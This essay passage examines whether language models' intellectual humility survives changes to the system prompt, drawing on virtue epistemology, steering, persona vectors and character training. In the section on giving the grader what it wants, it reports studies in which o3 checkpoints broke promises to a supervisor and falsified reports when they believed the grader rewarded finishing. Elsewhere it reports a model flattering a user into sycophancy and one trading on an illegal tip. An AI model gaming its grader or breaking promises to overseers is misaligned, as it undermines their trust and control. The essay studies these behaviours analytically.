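The models should reply in their own words, since a forced choice of letters can create failures that have nothing to do with character. If language models then judge which replies admit ignorance, the choice of judge can affect the results more than the prompt does. When Messing had three models judge whether answers were safe, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5 per cent. Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main sources of variance before spending money on the full test. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. In Kishore's simulation, all the judges favoured longer answers, and none of the reliability checks detected it. A judge of humility might likewise reward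 long, hedged replies, so people should mark a sample too.

The table shows results for three imaginary models. Each gap is the rate of admitting ignorance on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap in nine conditions | Gap for curt questions | Average gap | Lowest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 − 5 = 90 | 40 − 5 = 35 | 84.5 | 35 |
| B | 89.5 − 5 = 84.5 | 89.5 − 5 = 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
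| C | 95 − 90 = 5 | 95 − 90 = 5 | 5 | 5 |

Model C hedges about everything and fails everywhere, although it admits ignorance as often as model A does at its best. Models A and B have the same average, but A fails on curt questions. With 200 questions of each kind, asked once, the standard error of A's gap there is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 28 to 42, well below 50, so the claim about model A is false.

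A model tested in ten conditions is more likely to fail at least one by chance than a model tested in one. If its true gap were exactly 50 in every condition and the results were independent, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of falling significantly short in at least one. The researchers should therefore repeat any failed condition with 200 new questions before they reject the claim. They should not then average the failed condition with the other nine, because that would bring model A's average back up to 84.5.

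## Is a virtue that holds only in some conditions still a virtue?

Suppose a language model has a default system prompt, which applies unless someone replaces it. Under this prompt, the model says it doesn't know the answer to 95 per cent of the questions it can't answer and 5 per cent of those it can. A travel company then builds an app on the model and replaces the prompt with "You are a cheerful guide to Vale Seco. Keep replies short." Now the model says it doesn't know the answer to only 20 per cent of the questions it can't answer, and invents answers to the rest. It still says it doesn't know for 5 per cent of the questions it can answer.

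A cheerful guide can admit to not knowing a date, so the company's prompt gives the model no reason to invent one. The model's humility is therefore a local trait, and someone who expects virtues to be robust would not call it a virtue. But several philosophers have replied to situationists by defending human abilities that are limited in much the same way.

### Driving on ice

Ernest Sosa compares moral and intellectual competence with competence at driving. As Doris and Amaya explain it, bad weather or heavy traffic can upset people's driving, and many drivers are less skilled than they think. Yet plenty of people drive competently, and it would be absurd to deny this because they struggle in a snowstorm. Sosa concludes that situationism calls for "correction, not rejection" of virtue theory.

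On this account, a competence is a disposition to succeed when the agent's current condition (her "shape") and her surroundings (her "situation") are suitable, as when she is awake and sober and the light is good. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of this work, adds a third element, the "seat", or the basis of the competence in the agent. A drunk driver still has the seat of her driving skill but is in the wrong shape. For the model, the weights could be the seat, and the system prompt could be part of the shape or the situation. Sosa could then say that the model has a competence for admitting ignorance but exercises it only under suitable prompts.

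It is hard to say which prompts are suitable, because almost any ability looks good if its defender may choose the conditions. According to the overview, Sosa holds that the conditions in which a society values good performance help to settle this. People judge eyesight in good light because they care about how well others see in it. By that standard, the default prompt has no special status. If most people use the model through other companies' apps, they want honest answers there too, and a model that is humble only under its default prompt is like a driver who can manage only an empty car park. Inventing dates in response to a string of near-gibberish counts less against a model, much as skidding on black ice counts less against a driver.

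The comparison with driving also has a limit. A competent driver who notices ice slows down or stays at home, so part of her competence is knowing when not to trust her skill. A humble agent should likewise know when not to trust its other intellectual abilities. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa observes that a competition archer must shoot when her turn comes, with almost no choice about the distance, the light or how tired she is. A model doesn't choose its prompt either, but it can decline to answer by saying that it doesn't know. Bad conditions may excuse it for not knowing a date, but they are a weaker excuse for making one up.

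### Better than chance

In *Epistemic situationism and cognitive ability*, Turri uses a weaker standard. To have an ability, a person need only succeed more often than chance when she uses it in the relevant conditions. Turri's view of knowledge, which he calls abilism, is that knowledge is true belief that manifests such an ability, even if the ability fails more often than it succeeds. His definition of an ability resembles Doris's test for a trait, but Doris required a rate "markedly" above chance.

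Turri's main example of an unreliable source of knowledge is explanatory reasoning, which seems to go wrong at least as often as it goes right. A mechanic may be wrong twice about why an engine won't start before she gets it right, but most people would say that she then knows the cause. Turri adds that people clearly do better than chance, since Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could not otherwise have found their way to the laboratory.

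Turri's abilism doesn't rescue humility or open-mindedness as character traits, and Turri suspects that the situationist argument succeeds against responsibilism. But abilism does answer Olin and Doris's complaint that narrow abilities are uninspiring. Most individual pieces of knowledge, such as knowing that a colleague is at a party, are uninspiring too, so a theory of knowledge can accept that the abilities behind them are as well. *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to Turri, argues that knowledge does require reliability, and *Abilism Ascendant?* (2022) argues that Turri hasn't made the case for abilism.

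Suppose the model can answer half of the questions the travel app's users ask. It then answers "I don't know" to 12.5 per cent of all questions and to 20 per cent of those it can't answer. The 20 per cent rate is above chance, so by Turri's standard the model still has some ability to recognise its own ignorance. That ability is of little use to the tourists, who get invented answers to four in five of the questions the model can't answer.

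More surprisingly, abilism implies that if models can have knowledge at all, the model knows a date when it gives the right one through its ability to recall facts. This is so even though it would probably have invented a date if it hadn't known. On this view, an agent can know a great deal without any humility.

### Friendly surroundings

Duncan Pritchard accepts that the environment can make up for a person's limited ability. Alfano explains this with the case of a visitor who asks a passer-by for directions to a landmark. If the passer-by knows the town well, the visitor ends up knowing the way, though she did little except ask. In a misleading environment, however, even a careful investigator may reach a true belief that isn't knowledge. Pritchard thinks that someone who reaches the truth because a good mood has made her open-minded is like the visitor, since she succeeds partly through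 her own ability and partly through favourable circumstances.

In *Epistemic Situationism, Epistemic Dependence and the Epistemology of Education*, Carter and Pritchard (2014) call this reliance on outside factors "epistemic dependence". They agree with situationists that much human knowledge involves less achievement than people suppose. Axtell similarly holds that ordinary knowledge generally requires only a weak achievement, which may be easy in favorable conditions.

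Bland (2021), in *Cognitive bias, situationism, and virtue reliabilism*, gives the environment a role in virtue without lowering the standard for it. Bland argues that the shortcuts people use in perception and conversation are remarkably accurate, and that research on bias makes people look worse than they are because it mostly tests them alone. People reason much better in critical discussion, and Bland cites a forecasting project in which teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Being in a group doesn't always help. Asch's subjects were in groups, but nobody in those groups argued about the lines.

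The default prompt could count as friendly surroundings for the model, but friendly surroundings don't make a model humble. Epistemic dependence has more to do with what the user knows than with the model's character. A user can learn a date from the default assistant, much as a visitor can learn the way from a well-informed local. Using the travel app is more like visiting a town where people make up directions when they don't know the way, so the user may not gain knowledge even when the answer happens to be right.

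### Have these replies lowered the standard?

Alfano regards the replies of Sosa, Turri and Pritchard as concessions to situationism. Virtue epistemologists used to hold that a true belief is knowledge only if intellectual virtue played the main part in producing it. Alfano objects that Turri and Pritchard come close to saying that any part, however small, is enough.

Alfano's example is a student taking a multiple-choice test with four answers per question. Once during the test, she may ask the teacher to rule out two of the answers to a question. She does this on a question she has no clue about. She had already decided that one of the two remaining answers was wrong, so she picks the other one, believes it, and is right. Alfano expects virtue epistemologists to be reluctant to say that she knows the answer. But he argues that Turri and Pritchard would have to say she does, because she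 used some ability to reach it.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because Alfano doesn't say why the student had rejected the other answer. If she had a good reason, it isn't strange to say that she knows. If she had only a hunch, asking for help gave her an even chance, and she was right by luck. Turri could then deny that she knows, because abilism requires the true belief to manifest the ability, which excludes some kinds of lucky success. But he would have to say how much of a success must come from ability, and "better than chance" doesn't specify that.

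Doris and Amaya ask whether a competence that depends so much on circumstances can still serve as a virtue. They accept that there are competent drivers and that the label "safe driver" is useful to an insurer setting premiums. But people also treat virtues as ideals to live up to. The philosopher Philip Pettit concedes that virtue is "a frail reed" but still considers it worth aiming for, though others may find such a fragile ideal uninspiring. Doris and Amaya suspect that situationists would rather call these views reliabilism, so that nobody mistakes them for a defence of the ancient tradition of virtue.

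For language models, a label that says how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions is often all that people need. A company choosing a model for its app wants to know how often the model will bluff, not to find an ideal to live up to. "Admits ignorance 95 per cent of the time under its default prompt" is a useful answer. Calling the model humble would be less precise and more misleading, because buyers would expect it to stay humble when they asked it to be cheerful.

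### Patterns of "if" and "then"

The replies so far mostly defend abilities. Another approach is to look for character in how a person's behaviour varies across situations. In 1995 Walter Mischel, the critic of personality questionnaires, and Yuichi Shoda proposed the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS. Researchers who use it look for stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". For example, one boy might hit out when other children tease him but behave well when an adult tells him off, and another might do the reverse. The two boys could be equally aggressive on average despite their different patterns.

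CAPS explains such patterns by the mental states that link a situation to behaviour. A situation, which can be a mood as well as teasing or noise, affects how a person interprets events and what she expects, feels, wants and plans. These states affect one another and together produce behaviour, which in turn changes the situation. For example, if an adult's warning makes one child afraid and another resentful, the first may obey and the second may shout.

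Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied such patterns at an American summer camp and published the results in 1994. They looked at how children behaved in five situations: when another child approached or teased them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Alfano reports how consistent the children's behaviour was on a scale where 1 would be perfect: .19 for friendliness, .28 for whining, .32 for physical aggression, .41 for compliance and .47 for verbal aggression. These figures are higher than psychologists often find, but he considers them far too low for predicting what a particular child will do.

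Several philosophers have used CAPS to defend virtue, and Webber argues that it confirms that virtue is possible. Alfano objects that CAPS is only a framework for building theories of personality. It lists the kinds of things a theory can include, but it doesn't imply that anybody is honest or open-minded. He says that by 2017 nobody had used it to formulate a theory of virtuous character, let alone test one. The framework also allows for unconscious effects of trivial circumstances, which a virtue ought to withstand.

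A model's pattern is much easier to establish than a child's. With a few thousand runs, a researcher could confirm that the model admits ignorance about 95 per cent of the time under the default prompt and 20 per cent under the travel company's. But regularity isn't enough for character, since a thermostat is regular too. To count as character, a pattern across prompts should at least predict what the model does under untried prompts, not just record past results.

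Any changes in the model's behaviour should also have good reasons. A model that admits ignorance except when a user asks for fiction has an if-then pattern, just as the travel app's model does, but a humble novelist would make the same exception for fiction. CAPS can describe both models equally well, so identifying the humble one requires a separate account of which changes are reasonable.

Alfano, in *A plague on both your houses*, makes a similar distinction for people. He cites research on eight features of situations, such as whether there is a job to do and whether it is possible to deceive someone. These features explained 24 to 74 per cent of the variance in people's behaviour, compared with 3 to 18 per cent for five broad personality traits. All eight can give a person reasons to act differently, so their influence is compatible with character.

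This is good news for human virtue, but it doesn't apply to models. Researchers have directly measured large effects of trivial changes on some models. For example, renaming an imaginary investment firm made Llama 3.3 70B much more likely to trade on an illegal tip.

### Perhaps virtue is rare

A defender of robust virtues can keep the standard and say that few people meet it. For responsibilists who define knowledge in terms of virtue, this implies that knowledge is rare too. But the reply fits the experiments, which mostly show what ordinary people do.

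Alfano thinks the experiments raise a more serious problem. Someone who gives in to temptation is still responding to a consideration, though a bad one, whereas someone who becomes less friendly because a hidden cue has made her think of physical cold isn't responding to any consideration. If much of human behaviour were like the second case, people would not only fall short of virtue, but it would also be wrong to see them as creatures who respond to reasons. But he adds that effects of this kind have replicated poorly or not at all, which makes the reply from rarity more plausible than it was when philosophers first discussed it.

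Rarity also causes a problem for Zagzebski, who has proposed that people learn what "good person" means by pointing to an example and saying that a good person is someone like *that*. Alfano objects that if good people are rare, many of us will have nobody to point to. We can talk about uranium without having seen any because we rely on experts, but the experts on goodness would presumably be the good people, who would have to identify themselves. This argument seems to overlook that good people could also identify one another.

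Rarity would matter less for humble models than for humble people. A researcher doesn't need to be a good judge of character to find humble models, and can test for them by asking questions that a model can and can't answer and counting the results. If only one model in fifty passed, its developer could still run it for millions of users, so most conversations could be with a humble model. But the model in the travel app would not pass. Someone who defends the demanding standard by saying that virtue is rare has to say that this model lacks humility, even while it is admitting its ignorance under the default prompt.

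### A good answer without a good character

Sylvan, in *Responsibilism within Reason*, drops the requirement of character but keeps the responsibilist's concern with truth. On this view, words such as "conscientious" apply first to particular acts and attitudes, and a virtuous person is someone who tends to have virtuous attitudes. Zagzebski partly reverses this order, since she defines an act of virtue by reference to what a virtuous person would probably do. Sylvan objects that an imaginary person's virtues can't explain what is good about someone's actual belief.

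For Sylvan, a belief is good when it shows respect for truth. One form of respect, which Sylvan calls heedfulness, is to believe in line with the evidence because one is disposed to do so. The disposition can be local, confined to one subject for example, and the believer doesn't have to love truth. Sylvan discusses Sosa's example of an assassin who wants to know his victim's location only so that he can kill him. The assassin may still weigh the evidence responsibly.

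Situationists have less reason to attack this view than to attack Zagzebski's. Gilbert Harman, a leading situationist, holds a similar view of moral virtue. Alfano could still ask where all of people's good beliefs come from if they lack the traits. Sylvan can point to local dispositions, but psychologists would still have to find out how often those lead people to think well.

On Sylvan's view, a single "I don't know" from the model can be intellectually good even if the model has no lasting virtue, provided the answer comes from sensitivity to whether the model has the information. The difference between 95 and 5 per cent suggests that the model has this sensitivity under the default prompt. An invented date in the travel app would be a bad answer, but it would not make the earlier answer any worse.

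Sylvan does impose one condition that a model might not meet. Terms such as "conscientious" presuppose that the subject is capable of epistemic responsibility, which means roughly that it can be held answerable for what it believes. Someone who thinks models lack this capacity can call the admission accurate and useful, but not virtuous. Sylvan's standard is still easier for a model to meet than Zagzebski's, because it doesn't require a desire for truth.

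### When the user can't see the system prompt

Unlike a passenger who can see that it is snowing, the users of an app usually can't see its system prompt. Even if Sosa is right that the model has a competence under suitable prompts, a user needs some reason to think the app's prompt is suitable. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* describes his view that people can take some background conditions for granted without being negligent. For example, someone who looks at a wall to see its colour needn't first check the light bulbs. Similarly, a user could take a suitable prompt for granted if unsuitable ones were very rare.

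But suppose half the apps built on the model use the default prompt and half use prompts like the travel company's. Users ask 1,000 questions under each kind of prompt, and the model has the correct answer to 500 of them.

| | Default prompt | Company's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 475 | 475 |
| Invented answers | 25 | 400 |
| Share of answers that are false | 5% | 46% |

Across both kinds of app, 425 of the 1,375 answers (about 31 per cent) are false. A user who doesn't know which kind she has therefore shouldn't rely on an answer just because the model gave it confidently. This is true even if her app uses the default prompt, because she can't tell that it does.

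A user who happens to have the default prompt might still gain knowledge, depending on whose theory is right. Philosophers discuss a traveller who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts and correctly believes that it is a barn. According to the overview, Sosa holds that the traveller knows this, although she could easily have been wrong. By the same reasoning, the user could learn when the library opened. But hearing that she may already know the date doesn't help her decide whether to check it.

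Testing the app would help her more. She could make up the names of two towns and ask when each one's library opened. If the model admits ignorance both times, and its answers are independent, the probability that it is running under the default prompt rises from 50 per cent to

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.96.

The chance that its next confident answer is false then falls from 31 to about 8 per cent. This assumes that the model treats invented towns like real ones it knows nothing about. That may be too optimistic, because an unfamiliar name could itself make the model more cautious. The travel company can also rewrite its system prompt without telling anyone, and the user would then have to test the app again.

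## Why does a model's conduct vary, and can training make it steadier?

A language model may admit ignorance in response to one prompt and invent a date in response to another, even though its weights are the same. The weights might contain a tendency towards humility that some prompts suppress, in which case developers could try to strengthen it. Or the variation might come from a different tendency, such as a habit of giving whatever answer the user seems to want.

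### Looking for a trait inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a trait, researchers collect the activations for two sets of answers, one that shows a lot of the trait and one that shows little. The simplest method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, subtracts one average from the other:

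v = mean(h_high) − mean(h_low).

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, and v is the direction of the trait. If the two sets differ only in the trait, everything else should roughly cancel out. Researchers then test the direction by adding a multiple of it while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should produce more of the trait and a negative α less. This is called steering.

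In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used directions of this kind, which they called persona vectors, to represent traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (to state invented facts). According to *The Assistant Axis*, the vectors could be used to detect when further training had changed a model's character. The hallucination vector comes closest to a direction for humility, but the two are not the same, since a model could also avoid inventing facts by declining to answer anything.

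Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for five broad personality traits in one small model with eight billion parameters. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair containing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. They used a sparse autoencoder instead of averaging. This is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. The one for openness was active in 234 and 102. Both differences remained when the researchers reworded the reactions, so the features did not depend only on particular words.

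They then steered the model with each feature while it gave advice on everyday situations. The table shows the percentage of usable answers in which the model chose an option high in the trait, and includes results from a persona prompt for comparison.

| Trait | No change | Feature up | Feature down | Persona prompt up | Persona prompt down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 | 61.0 |
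| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 | 39.7 | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 | 10.2 | 22.1 | 12.6 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

All five features moved the choices in the expected direction, and at least 94 per cent of answers remained usable. The older method of subtracting averages did worse. It raised neuroticism to 92.9 per cent but left only 14.1 per cent of answers usable, and when used to steer towards conscientiousness, it made the model choose conscientious options less often.

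Steering barely changed openness, the trait nearest to open-mindedness. The gap between steering up and steering down was under three percentage points, compared with 21 points for the persona prompt. Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about open-mindedness, since openness as a personality trait isn't the same thing.

### Staying close to the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* examines the default character as a whole. Three open models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and again as themselves. The axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. A model's position along this axis measures how closely it resembles its usual self.

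In simulated conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Talk about a user's emotional troubles or whether the model was conscious moved them away from it. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant end, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. The models were therefore mostly reacting to each message, and ordinary requests could bring them back. For example, Qwen 3 32B had been playing a broker of illegal information and answering every unethical question. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

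One of the conversations concerns humility more directly. A user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher, and at first Qwen hedged. The user kept pushing, though without offering any real evidence, and Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers replayed the conversation with activation capping, which changes the activations only when the model drifts too far:

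h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula moves the model back up if it falls below τ and otherwise changes nothing. With capping, Qwen kept hedging. In a larger test, capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

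Making a model more like the Assistant may not make it more open-minded. When the researchers steered a Llama model that had not been through post-training towards the Assistant end, it described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. These were only self-descriptions, but they suggest that stabilising the default character may not strengthen all of its intellectual traits.

### Why a direction is not yet a virtue

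Steering experiments show that someone can change a model's conduct, but they don't show that its conduct stays constant when nobody intervenes. Zhang and colleagues applied the same steering in many situations and found that it shifted the model's average choices. To find out whether the model has a steady trait of its own, they would have to leave it unsteered and compare its activations and answers under different wordings.

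A humble model also has to be selective about when it admits ignorance. In the travel app, the model admitted ignorance on 20 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer and 5 per cent of those it could, a gap of only 15 points. Suppose steering raised these rates to 90 and 75 per cent. The model would invent far fewer dates, but it would withhold most of its correct answers. The gap would still be 15 points, so the model would be no better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

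A feature may also reflect only the model's understanding of a trait, much as a person can know what humility is without being humble. Zhang and colleagues found theirs by having the model read about other people's reactions, and a model needs some way to represent open-mindedness to follow a story about an open-minded person. Steering shows that the feature can also influence the model's own choices, but not that it normally governs them.

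### Giving the grader what it wants

The two wordings of the library question invite different kinds of answer. "Do you happen to know" invites the answer no. "Year the Vale Seco public library opened?" looks like a quiz question, for which a date might earn a mark and "I don't know" would earn nothing. A model with a robust disposition to give the expected kind of answer would admit ignorance in the first case and invent a date in the second, so its steady compliance would make its humility vary.

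This is plausible because training rewards models for answers that a grader, either a program or another model, scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

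Telling a model in its prompt what a grader rewards might make it suspect a test, so researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents, which said that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while its leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though using it was the way to finish the task.

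| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, in which the models could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The researchers also tested trivial matters of coding style, and found that as training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or leadership, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

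The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the models were not the product OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, "not as a global binary trait". The disposition to please the grader could therefore be a local trait, and anyone who uses it to explain variable humility needs evidence that it is steadier than humility.

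It also does not easily explain every effect of trivial influences. For example, the names of imaginary investment firms swayed Llama 3.3 70B, but they have no obvious connection to what a grader would reward.

The same method could test the explanation on humility. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward confidently stated dates while users want admissions of ignorance, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If only the first copy bluffed, the model's humility would depend on compliance with graders. If both copies admitted ignorance equally often, the model would have a steadier disposition of its own.

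### Training on many wordings

The most direct way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on many wordings of the same question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models. The simplest, shuffling all the wordings together, gave the highest accuracy on three of the models but didn't reliably make answers to the same question more consistent.

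A model's conduct may vary partly because different wordings of the same training example change its weights in different ways. In training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Sadrieh found that for 57 per cent of the weights, at least two wordings of the same example produced opposite adjustments. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. To reduce this, Sadrieh found the direction of adjustment most common among the wordings for each weight and averaged only the gradients that agreed with it.

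On the two smallest models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this roughly halved the variance in scores between wordings of the same question. Compared with other training methods, it lowered accuracy on one of these models but not the other. The advantage disappeared on the two models with eight billion parameters, possibly because Sadrieh trained them by adjusting a small set of added weights. Even after training, the gap between a model's scores on the best and worst wordings was 34 to 57 per cent of its average score.

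Most of the tasks involved classification or short answers, so the results provide little evidence about humility, but they show why consistency alone is the wrong target. Sadrieh examined six of the most variable questions on one test and found that the new method made the answers identical across wordings on four of them, but on one, the model was now wrong every time. A developer who rewarded a model only for giving the same answer to both versions of the library question could get one that always answers "1923". To train humility, the developer would have to reward the model, under every wording, for answering correctly when it has the answer and admitting ignorance when it doesn't.

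Varied training might not remove a disposition to please the grader either. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so training cannot distinguish the two. A model that aims to please the grader could learn to admit ignorance in every wording it was trained on, yet still bluff when it predicted that nobody would grade the answer or that the grader would prefer a date to an admission of ignorance.

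### Training a character

Another approach is to train a whole character and hope that good conduct follows from it in situations that training didn't cover. In 2024 Anthropic said it wanted to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness in Claude. It has also published a constitution, a set of principles for its models, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. These documents set out aims that outsiders can use as a standard for judging lapses, but only tests can show whether a model meets that standard, and the companies have not fully disclosed how they train for it.

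Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed a public version of this kind of training and tried it on three small open models. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, each made up of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions while following a constitution, and the researchers trained each small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the small model on thousands of descriptions it had written of its new character and on conversations it had held with itself. After this training, it showed the character without the constitution in its prompt.

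The trained characters were fairly durable. When users told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, these characters held up better on average than ones that came from a system prompt or from steering. In another test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation, the user wrote, "Tell me more," and the trained model continued. The test measured how well a classifier could recognise the character from the continuation, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores were between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had been through only the first stage of training, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for those that had also trained on their own descriptions.

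However, the traits that lasted were mostly ways of speaking. The constitution for the humorous character includes being comfortable joking about one's imperfections, but a model could do that while inventing a date. The remorseful character apologises constantly and plays down its abilities, which is closer to servility than to humility. Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether any of the characters admitted ignorance more often on questions they couldn't answer.

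Training a model to adopt a character can also make it less accurate. One of the characters is meant to tell hard truths and put humanity's flourishing first. Training Qwen 2.5 7B to adopt it lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B lost three points, and Gemma 3 4B changed little. A character that values candour should not make a model more prone to repeating misconceptions. Maiya and colleagues conclude that only their deliberately malicious character caused notable losses, but Qwen's drop is about four times its standard error. The same training raised Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning by more than ten points, so the overall effect on its abilities was mixed.

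### Calling a model humble

Alfano suggests an easier way to encourage good conduct in people. When others publicly and plausibly call someone curious, she tends to show more curiosity, so the description is partly self-fulfilling. Alfano calls the result factitious virtue and recommends that people keep charitably attributing intellectual virtues, but not vices, to one another.

*Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* (Alfano, 2013) uses the term more broadly for any simulation of virtue that relies on the power of situations. People can seek out circumstances in which they behave well, or arrange them in advance. In one experiment, researchers hung a picture above an honesty box in a university tearoom. In weeks when it showed a pair of eyes, people paid 2.76 times as much per cup as in weeks when it showed flowers. The experiment covered only one tearoom, and the eyes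 presumably didn't make anyone more honest elsewhere. A default system prompt that reminds a model to admit ignorance is a similar arrangement, and it too works only where someone has included it.

Telling a model "You are intellectually humble" differs from praising a person because the sentence also works as an instruction: post-training teaches models to adopt the characters that prompts describe. Most of the models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested acted in line with their questionnaire answers only within the same conversation, so self-descriptions can influence models for a short time. The paragraph that Sun and colleagues added also changed what agents reported, but it told them what to do rather than what they were like.

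A researcher could separate the effect of the label from that of the instruction by comparing three system prompts. One would say that the model is known for its intellectual humility, another would tell it to say when it doesn't know, and a third, as a control, would say that it is known for its punctuality. If the humility label made the model express more doubt, but equally so on questions it could and couldn't answer, the label would have produced a humble manner without the trait.

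A person can remember a compliment for years, but a model that starts a new conversation with the same weights and no stored memory will answer as if nobody had ever called it humble. Within a conversation, the effect might last after someone removes the label, because the model's earlier admissions of ignorance would still be in its context and could prompt more of them. To carry the effect into new conversations, developers would have to store it in memory or train it into the weights. Maiya and colleagues took something like the second approach when they trained models on the models' self-descriptions, and the resulting manner lasted without a label.

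For people, Alfano's proposal depends on attributing the virtue publicly, so that others hear it too. This is risky with a model, because if a company calls its model humble and the model keeps presenting guesses as facts, users who believe the company will check fewer of its answers.
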